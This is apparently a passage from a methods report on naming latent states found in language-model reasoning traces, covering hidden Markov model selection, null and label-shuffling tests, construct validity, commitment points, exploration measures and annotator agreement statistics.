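The analyst fits models with different numbers of states and keeps the one with the lowest score, using either AIC = 2p − 2 ln L or BIC = p ln T − 2 ln L. Here L is the highest likelihood the model can reach, p is the number of parameters and T is the number of observations. With 5,000 observations, each extra parameter adds a penalty of 2 to the AIC and about 8.5 to the BIC.

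Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017), in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, tested these criteria on simulated data resembling an animal's step lengths. Every simulation had two states, one with short steps and one with long steps. In seven scenarios they added a feature that the fitted models ignored, and in an eighth the models' assumptions were correct. They generated 100 data sets of 5,000 observations per scenario and fitted models with two to five states. The last column below, added for this report, lists where a similar feature might occur in a reasoning trace.

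| Feature the fitted model ignored | Runs in which the lowest BIC gave two states | Possible counterpart in a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers in 0.5% of the data | 30% | A few tokens with extreme activations |
| A heavier tail in one state | 0% | Activations that don't follow a normal distribution |
| Switching that depends on time of day | 14% | Switching that depends on position |
| Differences between individuals | 79% | Traces about different problems |
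| Stays with a typical length | 0% | Phases with a typical length |
| Memory of the last two states | 2% | Memory longer than one sentence |
| Correlation within a state | 5% | Consecutive sentences on one topic |
| None | 100% | |

The AIC did worse, giving two states in at most 3% of runs in each of the seven scenarios and in only 37% of runs when the model was correct.

Extra states improve the fit because they account for patterns the rest of the model misses. In the heavy-tail scenario, the long-step state produced more very long steps than the fitted distribution allowed, and a third state could cover them. That is fine for forecasting the next observation, but naming the third state would be a mistake because it results from a flaw in the assumed distribution.

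A third criterion, the integrated completed likelihood, gave two states in most runs in six of the seven scenarios. It favours states whose observations don't overlap, which suited these simulations. Pohle and colleagues warn that it can miss real states that produce similar data, such as resting and foraging when an animal takes short steps in both. It might be just as hard to tell "exploring" from "checking" using a model's activations.

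Real data gave the same result as the simulations. Pohle and colleagues fitted models to 25,103 hourly positions of a female muskox in Greenland, and both criteria kept improving up to nine states, the most they tried. With three states, the animal hardly moved in one, took steps averaging 59 metres with many turns in another, and covered 286 metres an hour in a fairly straight line in the third. With five states, two had average steps of 3.4 and 10.8 metres, but the collar's position error was about 10 metres, so the difference between them may only be variation in that error.

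They recommend choosing a plausible range for the number of states in advance, inspecting every fitted model, checking what it fails to explain, and using the criteria only for guidance. If several models remain reasonable, they recommend reporting them all. Their procedure also relies heavily on expert knowledge of the species. Biologists have watched muskoxen rest and feed, but this kind of knowledge is harder to carry over to language models. A researcher who picks five states because one of them then looks like "decision" has used the name to choose the partition, so the match can't count as evidence for the name.

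### A close fit with the wrong states

The fitted states can be wrong even when their number is right. In *The Statistical Geometry of Latent Recovery in Hidden Markov Models*, Pham, Le and colleagues (2026) study how wrong the hidden part of a model can be when the model reproduces the observations almost perfectly. In the models they study, each state produces normally distributed observations around its own centre.

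In one experiment, the true model had three states, with centres at −2, 0 and 2. Models with three, four and five states were fitted to 24 data sets of 2,048 short sequences each. The error in the distribution of observations was measured by the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. With five states it averaged only 0.040. The transition error was the sum of the absolute differences between a fitted state's probabilities of moving to the three true states and the correct probabilities, taken for the worst state. This error can't exceed 2, and it averaged 0.421 with five states, against 0.031 with three.

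Increasing the data from 128 to 2,048 sequences cut the five-state model's observation error by about three quarters, but cut the error in its worst state by only a little more than a third. When Pham and colleagues combined the fitted states nearest to the same true centre, the error in the combined transitions also fell by about three quarters. Claims about a group of states could therefore be supported with far fewer sequences than claims about the individual states in it.

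The reason is that surplus states can duplicate one true state, and the observations don't determine how the duplicates divide the work. Pham and colleagues give an exact case. The true process has two states, a and b, and a fair coin toss decides the next state each time. A fitted model splits a into two copies with the same centre:

- After a₁, the process always stays in a, moving to either copy with probability 1/2.
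- After a₂, it always moves to b.
- After b, it moves to a₁ or a₂ with probability 1/4 each and stays in b with probability 1/2.

This model produces exactly the same distribution of observations as the coin tosses, for sequences of any length, so no amount of data could distinguish the two. Yet a₁ looks like "staying" and a₂ like "about to leave". The names would even seem to predict behaviour, because software that infers states from the whole sequence uses later steps to label earlier ones. If a and b are easy to tell apart, it will label a step as a₂ whenever the next step is b.

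Even with the correct number of states, a fit can misplace their centres when they are close together. With two states half a unit apart, only 2 of 16 fits to 128 sequences put a fitted centre close enough to each true one. All 16 did so when the gap was 1.5 units, but at the smaller gap this took 8,192 sequences. The error can also grow with the number of neighbouring centres. In the worst-case bounds, halving the smallest gap multiplies the possible error in the centres by 4 if four states form two separate pairs, and by 64 if all four are close together.

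These results assume that true states exist, that they all have the same spread, and that the analyst knows that spread. These assumptions may all fail for activations, so the theory gives a reason for caution but doesn't tell a researcher how many sentences are enough. Its practical advice applies more easily. It recommends comparing centres across seeds and resampled data, and not interpreting them separately if they keep merging and splitting while the fit stays equally good.

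### Reproducible states that don't exist

Agreement between fits can also be misleading. Schweiger, Saurabh and Pressé (2025), in *A cautious user's guide in applying HMMs to physical systems*, simulated a particle jostled by heat in a single energy well, like a marble rattling in a bowl. The well has only one stable position, but the particle moves smoothly, so it stays on one side for a while before drifting to the other.

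A hidden Markov model with two states returned a clean record of switches between two positions. Choosing the number of states by BIC gave three, including a short-lived "intermediate" one, and the resulting record was essentially identical to that of a model fixed at three states. A more elaborate method that learns the number of states also produced states between the extremes. None of these intermediate states corresponded to a separate well. A researcher with only the outputs would have seen that different methods gave an intermediate state.

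The count also depended on how the data were recorded. With two wells and perfect, rapid measurements, the BIC gave five states, the maximum allowed. Averaging the record over longer intervals or adding measurement noise reduced the count to the correct two. The correct answer was known here, but someone who didn't know it could keep averaging until the number looked right. Cutting a reasoning trace into tokens, 32-token rows or sentences involves the same sort of choice. So a partition that stays stable across new seeds still has to be compared with data that contain no states.

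### Null tests

One test is to shuffle the sentences within each trace while keeping their activations unchanged, refit the switching model, and check whether its states last as long and predict as well as before. In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, shuffling made the states much less persistent, and the model no longer outperformed a single linear rule. K-means ignores order, so shuffling leaves its clusters unchanged and can alter only the transitions between them.

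Shuffling is an easy test to pass. It destroys every kind of order, including slow drift, and the particle in its single well would pass because its position at one moment depends on its position just before. A harder test asks what the procedure finds in realistic data from one regime:

1. Fit a single rule to the real sequences, xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + b + noise, with a term for position in the trace if activations drift as the trace goes on.
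2. Simulate new sequences of the same number and lengths from that rule. Draw the noise from the rule's own errors on the real data, so that heavy tails and outliers carry over.
3. Run the whole procedure on each simulated data set, including the choice of the number of states.
4. Compare the real data with the simulations on measures fixed in advance, such as the gain in prediction on unused traces or the agreement between seeds.

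If 99 simulated data sets all show a smaller gain than the real one, a gain that large would occur about one time in a hundred under the single rule. If many of them show a gain as large, the procedure finds states of this quality where there are none. Passing the test is evidence only against the particular rule that the researcher simulated. If that rule was linear, a single nonlinear rule might still produce the same gain.

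### Shuffling the labels

A label-permutation test keeps the fitted model as it is and shuffles only the state labels. With a switching model, the researcher predicts each new activation using the assigned state's own rule and computes R², the share of variance the predictions explain. Next comes a random shuffle of the labels, so that many steps get the wrong rule, and a second R². After many shuffles,

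Δ = R²(assigned labels) − average R²(shuffled labels)

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* reports such a drop, averaged over 50 shuffles, under the name "state-swap ablation".

Suppose a quantity rises by 1 at every step in state U and falls by 1 at every step in state D, and the two states are equally common. With the right labels, the model predicts every change exactly, so R² = 1. With shuffled labels, it applies the wrong rule to half the steps and misses each of those by 2. The mean squared error is then 2 and the variance is 1, so R² = 1 − 2 = −1. The drop is Δ = 2, but a single-regime model, which has no separate states, would score 0. Only half of the drop is an improvement over that model, and the other half comes from applying the wrong rule. A report should therefore give the single-regime score next to Δ.

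The test can also give high scores to labels that were computed from the very changes they are meant to predict. Suppose a series has only one regime, its changes are pure noise, normally distributed with variance 1, and each step is labeled by whether the value rose or fell. The average change is about +0.80 among the rises and −0.80 among the falls. Predicting with those averages gives R² = 0.64, and shuffling the labels lowers it to −0.64, a drop of 1.27 even though the series has no distinct states. The drop disappears if the researcher assigns each label using only earlier steps. Methods that infer states from the whole sequence carry this risk, so the test should use labels computed without the step they are meant to predict.

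With that precaution, a large Δ shows that the partition carries information about how activations change. It doesn't show what a state does in the network, because the shuffle alters only a column in the analyst's table, not the language model.

### Networks whose target states are known

No one has a list of the true states of a language model, but researchers can train a small network on a process whose states they know. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* with recurrent networks, which carry a list of activations forward from one step to the next. The networks received random noise as input and learned to produce sequences of three symbols that statistically matched those from a chosen hidden Markov model. The targets included chains of two, three, four and five states, a three-state model in which any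 state could follow any other, and a four-state ring.

The networks reproduced the statistics well. Without input, the activity always settled at a single point, rather than at a separate resting point for each hidden state. With noise, it moved around closed loops, slowing down in some regions and moving quickly between them. Each slow region had a different preferred output symbol.

When Torre and colleagues increased the number of states in the chains from two to five, the networks kept the same slow regions and produced the finer gradations through how their output weights read out the loop. Fitting a hidden Markov model to the symbols from a five-state network could therefore correctly give five states, even if clustering the network's activity by where it lingers correctly gave fewer. The five states describe the process that the network imitates, not five separate parts of the network.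 No measure of fit to the symbols could reveal the mistake of naming them as if they were separate parts.

These networks had at most 200 hidden units and were trained on a very simple task, so they don't show how language models represent anything. They are still an example of correctly recovered states that don't match a trained network's internal organisation.

### When to keep the identifiers

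The researcher should set the cut-offs before looking at the results, because it is easy to excuse an unstable state that already has an attractive name. One workable rule requires an overlap of at least 0.75 between matched states. That minimum is a convention, and a higher one may suit a state that will control a monitor.

1. If the single-regime simulations produce states as good as the real ones, keep the identifiers for the whole partition and stop.
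2. If a state's typical overlap across seeds or data splits is below 0.75, keep its identifier.
3. If two unstable states exchange sentences mainly with each other, merge them and test the merged state.
4. If a state survives new seeds and new data but not a neighbouring number of states, an adjacent layer or another kind of pooling, keep the identifier and attach the settings, as in "C10, twelve clusters, layer 15, averaged over tokens".

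If the twelve-sentence example were typical of many refits, and the simulations had ruled out a single regime, the researcher could look for a name for A. B and C would still be labelled only by letter. But B and C together contain the same eight sentences as states 1 and 3 together, so the researcher could treat those eight as one state and look for a name that fits them all.

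## What the names decision and exploration predict

Once a state has survived refitting, researchers can write down what a name predicts, including the results that would make them give it up, before reading any of the state's sentences. Reading fifty sentences first and picking a word that fits is less reliable, because someone who already has "decision" in mind can see deciding in almost any sentence. A list of moves looks like weighing, a restated map looks like gathering reasons, and a repeated answer looks like confirming.

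### Construct validity

Psychologists have the same problem when they test for traits that no single observation can establish. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) sets out the evidence such tests need. A construct is an attribute postulated to explain the test scores, and construct validity is the support for interpreting the scores as measures of that attribute.

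In Cronbach and Meehl's example, scores on test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. A researcher can use X to predict this sweating without saying what X measures. But if the researcher says that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic aspiration, since ambitious students might sweat at the same news. The two interpretations lead to different predictions in other cases, such as a threat to the student's money. Cronbach and Meehl then suppose that X is almost unrelated to social class, career aims and values. That makes it fairly safe to reject "academic aspiration", so the lack of correlation with these traits supports the name "anxiety" as much as the positive correlations do.

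"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" holds that a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it to other things, called a nomological network. A small network for "decision" might include the laws that an agent's preference changes less after a decision than before it, and that decisions come sooner when only one move makes sense. People who accept different networks can draw opposite conclusions from the same data. If one psychologist counts repressed hostility as aggression and another counts only open attacks, evidence that convinces the first that a test measures aggression may convince the second that it doesn't. Researchers will disagree in the same way if one uses "decision" for the moment of choice and another for the weighing that leads up to it.

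Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, added two requirements. Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring the same attribute agree. Discriminant validity means that a measure doesn't agree too closely with measures of attributes that are supposed to be different.

They found that published tests often failed both. In one data set, schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings evidently depended more on the method than on courtesy. In another, measures of animals' hunger and thirst from an activity wheel barely distinguished the two drives, since they correlated 0.87, about as closely as each measure correlated with itself on a retest.

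Agreement with one set of sentence labels isn't enough to justify naming a latent state, particularly if the same annotator labeled both "deciding" and "exploring". The researcher also needs a measure that doesn't depend on reading the text. A "decision" state fails the discriminant requirement if it follows position in the trace as closely as it follows the agent's choice.

### When the preferred move stops changing

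The forced answers that Okcu and colleagues collected in the grid world provide such a measure. The reasoning up to each point where they asked for a move is called a prefix. If π_k(a) is the probability of move a at prefix k, the preferred move is

â_k = argmax_a π_k(a)

and the commitment point is

k_com = min { k : â_k′ = â_k for every k′ ≥ k }

It is the earliest measured prefix after which the preferred move never changes. They measured up to 80 prefixes per decision, usually 20 tokens apart, or 98,310 in total across 1,276 decisions.

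The formula always returns a commitment point, even for a preference that never settles, because the last unbroken run has to start somewhere. The point's position can therefore be evidence that a preference settled, but its existence alone is not. The median position was 0.49 of the way through the trace, and the preference changed 6.0 times on average before it. With about 77 prefixes per decision, changes at that average rate, spread evenly over every trace, would typically put the last one about 0.89 of the way through. The chance that the preferred move would differ at the next prefix also fell from 0.133 in the first tenth of the trace to 0.019 in the last tenth. This suggests that preferences do settle, although a mix of decisions with many changes and decisions with few could also make the median earlier.

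The agent's preference usually stabilises before its text names a choice. Okcu and colleagues could also find a textual commitment in 753 decisions, meaning a concluding sentence that names the move the agent eventually made, with no later sentence naming a different one. The preference stabilised first in all but one of these decisions (99.87%), by a median of 523 tokens. A keyword rule that relies on an announced answer would typically place the "decision" that much too late, and it might find no such answer in the other 41% of decisions.

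Part of the lag comes from requiring that no other move appear later, since a model can favour "up" early and still mention "left" afterwards. But a looser rule, based on the first mention of any move as a candidate, can place the decision too early. That mention came at a median of 0.30 of the trace, and only 37.0% of decisions had reached their commitment point by then.

An observer cannot compute the commitment point while the agent is reasoning, because the formula needs every later prefix. Confidence is an imperfect substitute. When the model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, the chance of at least one later switch was still 0.089. An observer, who doesn't know the eventual move, would face at least that chance of a switch, because the move above 0.9 is sometimes one the agent later abandons. A state assigned in real time could therefore be called "probably settled" at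 best.

The commitment point also depends on the map, the prompt and the length of the trace. On turns when the model eventually moved right, it gave that move an average probability of 0.66 before any reasoning. The corresponding average was 0.14 for both up and down. The median commitment point was 39% of the way through the trace for decisions to go right and 61% for decisions to go down. It was 32% in the shortest quarter of traces and 60% in the longest. Anyone comparing commitment sentences with other sentences should match them on trace length and on the move chosen. Otherwise, they could mistake a state that is merely more common in long traces for one associated with deciding.

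### Event, process and readiness

"Decision" can refer to at least three different things in a trace, and each makes its own predictions:

- **An event.** The preference changes for the last time. A state with this name should be brief and unusually common at the commitment point.
- **A process.** The model compares options. The state should fill the stretch in which the preference keeps changing, and become rare once it stops.
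- **Readiness to answer.** The model can give the answer if someone asks now. The state should appear whenever a forced answer would be right, and disappear if the model loses the answer again.

Published definitions of commitment don't all pick out the same one. *Drop the Act* (2026) defines the commitment point as the first prefix at which the forced answer matches the reference answer, which is closer to readiness, since the model may drop that answer at the next step. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* separates the two, and speaks of commitment only if the answer stays correct at every later boundary it measures. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, look for an event, but a different one from Okcu and colleagues. If pᵢ is the model's confidence in its preferred answer after sentence i, their boundary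 is the sentence with the largest rise:

i* = argmaxᵢ (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁)

An invented trace with eight prefixes shows how much these definitions can differ. The correct move is up, which is stated only at the end of the text.

| Prefix | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred move | right | up | up | left | up | up | up | up |
| Its probability | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

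The first correct forced answer comes at prefix 2, the last change of preference at prefix 5, the largest rise in confidence at prefix 6 and the announcement at prefix 8. A state concentrated at prefix 6 would count as "decision" for the research group that uses the largest rise in confidence, but not for the other three.

The choice of definition also affects whether the transition looks sudden or gradual. Scalena and colleagues report a sharp transition, and Okcu and colleagues a gradual one, although both studied gpt-oss-20b. In that model's maths traces, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The task probably explains some of the disagreement. A grid-world agent chooses among four moves and gives its eventual move an average probability of 0.34 before it starts reasoning, whereas the answer to a maths problem may have almost no probability until the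 model calculates it. Scalena and colleagues also excluded traces in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, or in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5, so every trace they kept had room for a large jump in confidence. A prediction that "decision" states mark a sudden jump should therefore specify the kind of task.

They also trained probes to detect the boundary without hindsight. On maths traces from gpt-oss-20b, the probe fired too early in 6% of traces and exactly at the boundary in 27%. On traces from Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, it missed the boundary altogether in 25%. These rates may be good enough for saving tokens, one of the researchers' aims, but a report that calls the probe's output "decision" should give the rates alongside that name.

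A researcher who means the event, and plans to use the definition of Okcu and colleagues, could write down these predictions before opening the state:

1. The state is at least one and a half times as common at commitment points as at other sentences in the same relative position, in traces of similar length.
2. The excess remains when the model commits before its text has named any move.
3. At equal confidence and equal position, a later switch is less likely after this state than after the others.
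4. The state comes earlier in the trace on maps where a single move is clearly best.

The factor of one and a half is arbitrary, but the researcher has to fix some figure in advance. If the first prediction fails, that should be enough to drop the name. If only the second fails, a name that refers to mentioning moves would fit better. The fourth tests whether the name also fits a case that wasn't used to choose it, which matters because a state could pass the others due to some peculiarity of one map.

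### Choosing for information

In research on learning and choice, exploration means choosing an option partly for what one will learn from it, even though another option looks better right now. To call a choice exploration, we need to know what the chooser expected from each option, what it could learn, and whether it could use that knowledge later.

In the grid world of Okcu and colleagues, the agent sees the whole map, its moves have fixed effects, and it receives no record of earlier turns. It therefore can't use a move to give up progress on one turn and learn something for the next. If it wanders, it may be confused or careless, but calling the wandering "exploration" would be a mistake.

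Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, designed the "Horizon Task", in which exploration makes sense. People choose between two slot machines with different average payouts. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) describes a version in which one machine averages 40 or 60 points and the other differs by 4 to 30 points. The experimenter dictates the first four plays. In some games the player plays each machine twice, and in others one machine once and the other three times. The player then has either one free choice or six.

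Information is more useful when six choices remain than when only one does, so exploration should increase with the number of choices remaining, called the horizon. In directed exploration, the player favours the less-known machine. In random exploration, choices become noisier, so the player sometimes tries the worse-looking machine by chance. Wilson and colleagues found that people did more of both when the horizon was longer.

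Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017), in *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random*, exploration, model the choice as

p(right) = 1 / (1 + exp((ΔR + A·ΔI + B) / σ))

ΔR is the estimated payout of the left machine minus that of the right. ΔI is 1 if the player knows less about the left machine, −1 if less about the right, and 0 if the player knows both equally well. A is the bonus for information, B is a preference for one side, and σ is the noise in the choice.

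Suppose the right machine looks 4 points better, the left is less known, and the player has no preference for either side. With noise of σ = 8 and no bonus, the player chooses left 38% of the time. Adding a bonus of 6 points for the less-known machine raises this to 56%. Doubling the noise instead raises it to 44%, and more noise would move it closer to 50% but never past it. If the less-known machine also looked better, a bonus would make the player choose it more often, while more noise would make the player choose it less often.

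Researchers concentrate on the first free choice because later ones are harder to interpret. Players tend to return to the machine that pays well and so learn more about it. After a few turns, the worse-looking machine is usually also the less-known one, and an observer can't tell which property attracted the player. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* treats the one-choice games as a baseline that controls for people's like or dislike of ambiguity and for ordinary variability in behaviour. Only the increase from the one-choice games to the longer ones counts as exploration.

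Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of exploration depend on different processes. When Zajkowski and colleagues inhibited part of the frontal cortex with magnetic pulses, the information bonus in long games fell by about 4.8 points, but the noise didn't measurably change. The effect on directed exploration was modest in the simpler analysis of choices (p = 0.036). Still, a researcher who calls both kinds "exploration" may be combining two things that can change separately.

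### Measurements in language models

Several studies have applied methods of this kind to language models. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) gave models slot-machine problems. It tested models that have a built-in reasoning mode with the mode on and off, using the same prompt. Applied to latent states, this comparison can show whether a proposed exploration state occurs with exploratory choices or just with writing a reasoning trace.

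*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) estimated how much models' choices of elements to combine depended on uncertainty about an element and on "empowerment", meaning how far an action expands future possibilities. Most models had empowerment weights near zero, while OpenAI's o1 had a higher weight than people did. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, increased reliance on uncertainty but had no detectable effect on empowerment. The added randomness more likely led models to pick rarely used elements by chance than to seek information, in which case the uncertainty weight partly measures varied output.

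Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) found in *Semantic Bandits* that wording also affects exploration. Models explored less when the labels on their options suggested which would give higher rewards. This improved performance when the labels were accurate and severely harmed it when they weren't. Models also explored much more with negative rewards than with equivalent positive ones, which Austin and colleagues link to the scale of rewards that models come to expect from their training data.

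That second result raises a doubt about the name. Subtracting the same amount from every reward leaves ΔR unchanged, so a chooser that explores to gain information should behave as before. But a model with a positive starting estimate for untried options will rate one of them above an option that has just returned −10, and will switch to get more points. Zajkowski and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in people, since a higher starting estimate favours the less-known machine in much the same way as an information bonus does. Comparing long games with short ones removes the problem, provided the starting estimate is the same in both.

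Researchers who name states inside a model often have no choices or rewards to base the names on. In *LaTER*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) feed a model's activations back in as input for a while, without having it write any words, and then let it write out its reasoning. They call the silent phase "exploration", partly because entropy tends to rise during it. With this method, Qwen3-14B used about a third fewer tokens on a set of competition maths problems, and its accuracy rose from 70.0% to 73.3%. Those gains show that the method is useful, but not that the silent phase is a search. Entropy could also rise because the model becomes less certain as it processes a kind of input it never saw in training. Li and colleagues argue that the activations don't drift arbitrarily, because they often approach a point where the model would normally stop writing, but they also say that entropy doesn't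 fully explain the phase.

In Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, the name is true by construction. Their artificial agent moves through a branching maze of 127 positions. In its exploratory mode, it favours moves with a high expected information gain:

EIG = (uncertainty before the move) − (average uncertainty expected after it)

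Agents that always explored learned the maze's layout well but took a long time to reach the reward. The quickest agents switched to seeking the reward with a probability of about 0.025 to 0.05 at each exploratory step. An agent that switches this way would make a good positive control, because any tests for "exploration" that fail to pick out its exploratory mode are faulty.

To adapt the definition to a reasoning trace, one could say that a model explores when it spends tokens on an option that its forced answer doesn't currently favour, and does so more when what it learns can still affect the outcome. The remaining token budget would serve as the horizon. A researcher could stop many traces midway, tell the model that it has either 200 or 2,000 tokens left, and compare how often the state occurs in the next sentence. The comparison is fair only if a separate check shows that the model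 adjusts to the budget at all.

### Rival names

Hesitation words are common after the choice has settled, although they are probably the most tempting evidence for "exploration". In the grid world, words about checking were 3.73 times as dense after the commitment point as before it. Scalena and colleagues likewise found that sentences after their boundary often began with hedges, although the answer hardly changed from then on. These later checks may still be real, since a real check can find no mistake. But a state rich in "wait" and "but" could consist mostly of text written after the model's preference had stopped changing.

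Position in the trace can similarly produce what looks like a sign of deciding. In the grid-world traces, the share of sentences that conclude or answer rose from 1% before commitment to 12% after it. Okcu and colleagues repeated the comparison at sham commitment points drawn from traces of similar length and found that the rise was no larger than ordinary progress through the trace would produce. The fall in the share of sentences that read the map, from 68% to 29%, was larger than at the sham points.

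Each row of this table gives a case in which a name and one of its rivals lead to different expectations.

| Name | Rival name | Where to look | If the name is right | If the rival is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Late position | Commitment sentences and others at the same relative position | State is more common at commitment | Equally common |
| Decision | High confidence | Sentences long after commitment, with confidence still above 0.9 | State is rare | State stays common |
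| Decision | Mentioning an option | Commitments made before the text names a move | State occurs | State is absent |
| Decision | Readiness to answer | Prefixes with the correct forced answer, which the model later drops and regains | State waits for the last change | State occurs at the first correct answer |
| Exploration | Uncertainty | Equally uncertain choices with one or six choices left | More common with six | Equally common |
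| Exploration (directed) | Varied output | Choices of the worse-looking option, when it is the less known or the better known of the two | More common when it is less known | Equally common |
| Exploration | Hope of a better reward | The same problem with a constant subtracted from every reward | No change | More common when rewards are negative |
| Exploration | Change of topic | Shifts to formatting or to restating the question | State is absent | State occurs |
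| Exploration | Hesitation words | Trials of a little-known option in text without "wait" or "but" | State occurs | State is absent |
| Exploration | Recovery from error | Trials of a little-known option when no mistake has come before | State occurs | State is absent |

In the table, "decision" means the event. Someone who means the process should expect the state to occur before the last change of preference, and needs different comparisons. "Varied output" is a rival only to directed exploration, because random exploration is itself varied output that increases when information is worth more. To separate random exploration from noise, the researcher has to compare long games, where information is worth more, with short ones.

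Recorded traces and forced answers are enough to test all four "decision" rows. Most of the "exploration" rows need a task with rewards, options about which the model has different amounts of information, and later choices that can use what it learns. A researcher whose data come from maths problems or a fully visible map will have to collect new data or choose a more modest name, such as "considers an option it doesn't currently prefer".

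## Comparing states with behaviour and annotations

After writing down the predictions, a researcher can compare the state with forced answers, which record what the agent would have done at each point, or with annotators' labels for what each sentence does. Either can appear to confirm a bad name if the researcher chose the name from the same sentences, or if the state tends to occur late in the trace.

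### Separating naming from testing

Someone who names C10 after reading a hundred of its sentences can't use the same hundred to test the name. The test needs sentences that played no part in the choice:

1. Divide whole trajectories (complete runs of the agent) into a naming half and a testing half.
2. Choose the name from the naming half, and write a rule for deciding whether a sentence fits it. Write a rule for the strongest rival name too.
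3. Draw sentences from the state at random in the testing half. Pair each with a sentence from another state at about the same place in the same trace.
4. Remove the cluster identifiers, shuffle the sentences and give them to at least two annotators. They should work separately, without knowing the partition or which name the researcher favours.
5. Measure how well the annotators agree. If they agree poorly, rewrite the rules and start again with fresh sentences.
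6. Compare how often the name fits inside the state with how often it fits the paired sentences.

The draw has to be random because the most prominent members of a group can be atypical. When Murray, Ni and colleagues (2025) named clusters of papers in *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents*, they found that the most cited papers in one oncology cluster lacked the cardiology terms common in the rest of it. The sentences nearest a k-means centre could also be atypical of their cluster.

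Annotators need to be blind to the state labels because someone who knows that a borderline sentence came from the "decision" state will tend to read it as a decision.

### How far to trust the annotations

Two annotators can agree often just because one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Murray and colleagues had two annotators choose a name for each of 50 clusters of plant biology papers from four options. The annotators agreed on 38 clusters, or 76%. Two people guessing at random would agree on 25%, so κ = 0.68.

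The same 76% agreement would be less impressive in the grid world. Before commitment (the point after which the agent's preferred move no longer changes), 68% of sentences are labelled as reading the map, 25% as working on the problem and 1% as concluding, which leaves about 6% for checking. Annotators who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree 53% of the time, so 76% agreement would give a κ of only 0.49.

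Okcu and colleagues used a language model to label their sentences because there were 141,377 of them. To check the model's labels, they labelled 152 sentences themselves without seeing its answers. They computed the precision of each label, which is the share of the model's uses of that label that matched their own. Precision was 0.91 for concluding or answering, 0.78 for solving, 0.73 for reading the map and 0.32 for "meta-checking", which covers sentences that check the reasoning itself.

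About two in three "meta-checking" labels were therefore wrong. If someone named a state "verification" because every sentence in it had this label, only about a third of those sentences would be actual checks, assuming the annotator was no more accurate there than elsewhere. A poor match with the label wouldn't refute the name either, because the annotator might have mislabelled the sentences. Okcu and colleagues treat the category as exploratory.

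The precision figures are uncertain. If 25 of the 152 sentences had the meta-checking label and 8 of those labels were correct, the 95% interval would run from about 17% to 52%. Precision also doesn't measure how many real instances the annotator missed, so a state could contain many checking sentences that the annotator never labelled.

Another problem is that the annotator was gpt-oss-20b, the same model whose activations the researchers had clustered. If that model groups sentences oddly, this could affect both the clusters and the labels, which would then agree with each other better than either agreed with a human reader. A different model or a person would have been safer.

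### Normalised mutual information

To compare a whole partition with a whole set of labels, researchers often use mutual information. Let p(s, l) be the share of sentences that are in state s and have label l. Then

I(S; L) = Σ p(s, l) log [ p(s, l) / (p(s) p(l)) ]

This is the amount by which knowing a sentence's state reduces uncertainty about its label. It is zero when the two are unrelated. A common way to put it on a scale from 0 to 1 is to divide by the average entropy of the states and the labels:

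NMI = 2 I(S; L) / (H(S) + H(L))

Suppose state A contains 40 "solving" and 10 "reading" sentences, and state B contains 10 "solving" and 40 "reading". Guessing the more common label in each state would be right for 80 of the 100 sentences. But the mutual information is only 0.28 bits, and the states and labels each have an entropy of 1 bit, so the NMI is 0.28. Readers used to percentages will find NMI scores surprisingly low.

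Okcu and colleagues got an NMI of 0.131 between their twelve clusters and the semantic labels, using 20,366 sentences that they could align exactly. In the balanced two-state case, an NMI of 0.131 would correspond to guessing the label right 71 times in 100, against 50 by chance. The clusters are therefore related to the semantic labels, but too weakly for "solving" or "reading" to replace a cluster number.

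The number of groups also affects the score. If twelve equal clusters each contained only one of four equally common labels, the NMI would be 0.72 instead of 1, because the clusters divide the data more finely than the labels do. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, object to this kind of normalisation because it makes the score depend on the algorithm's output for spurious reasons. In their tests, such biases significantly changed which algorithm looked best. Dividing the mutual information by H(L) alone gives a score that is easier to interpret, because it is the share of the uncertainty about the label that the states remove.

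Unrelated partitions can also score above zero. *Resampled Mutual Information for Clustering and Community Detection* (2024) gives the extreme example of a partition that puts every item in its own group, which doesn't help in understanding the labels but still has positive mutual information with them. The adjusted version of the measure corrects for chance in the same way as the adjusted Rand index. For twelve equal clusters and four equal labels, the expected NMI from chance is about 0.1 with 100 sentences and about 0.0004 with 20,366. Chance therefore can't explain the 0.131 in the grid world, but the same score from 100 sentences would be almost no evidence that the clusters and labels are related.

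None of these versions can show whether a single state's name is justified. NMI sums over the whole table, so the score could be low even if one cluster matched one label closely, because the other eleven might match nothing. The low score was a good reason for Okcu and colleagues to keep numbers instead of names for the partition as a whole, but whether C10 should have a name depends on what happens at C10 sentences.

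### The clusters around commitment

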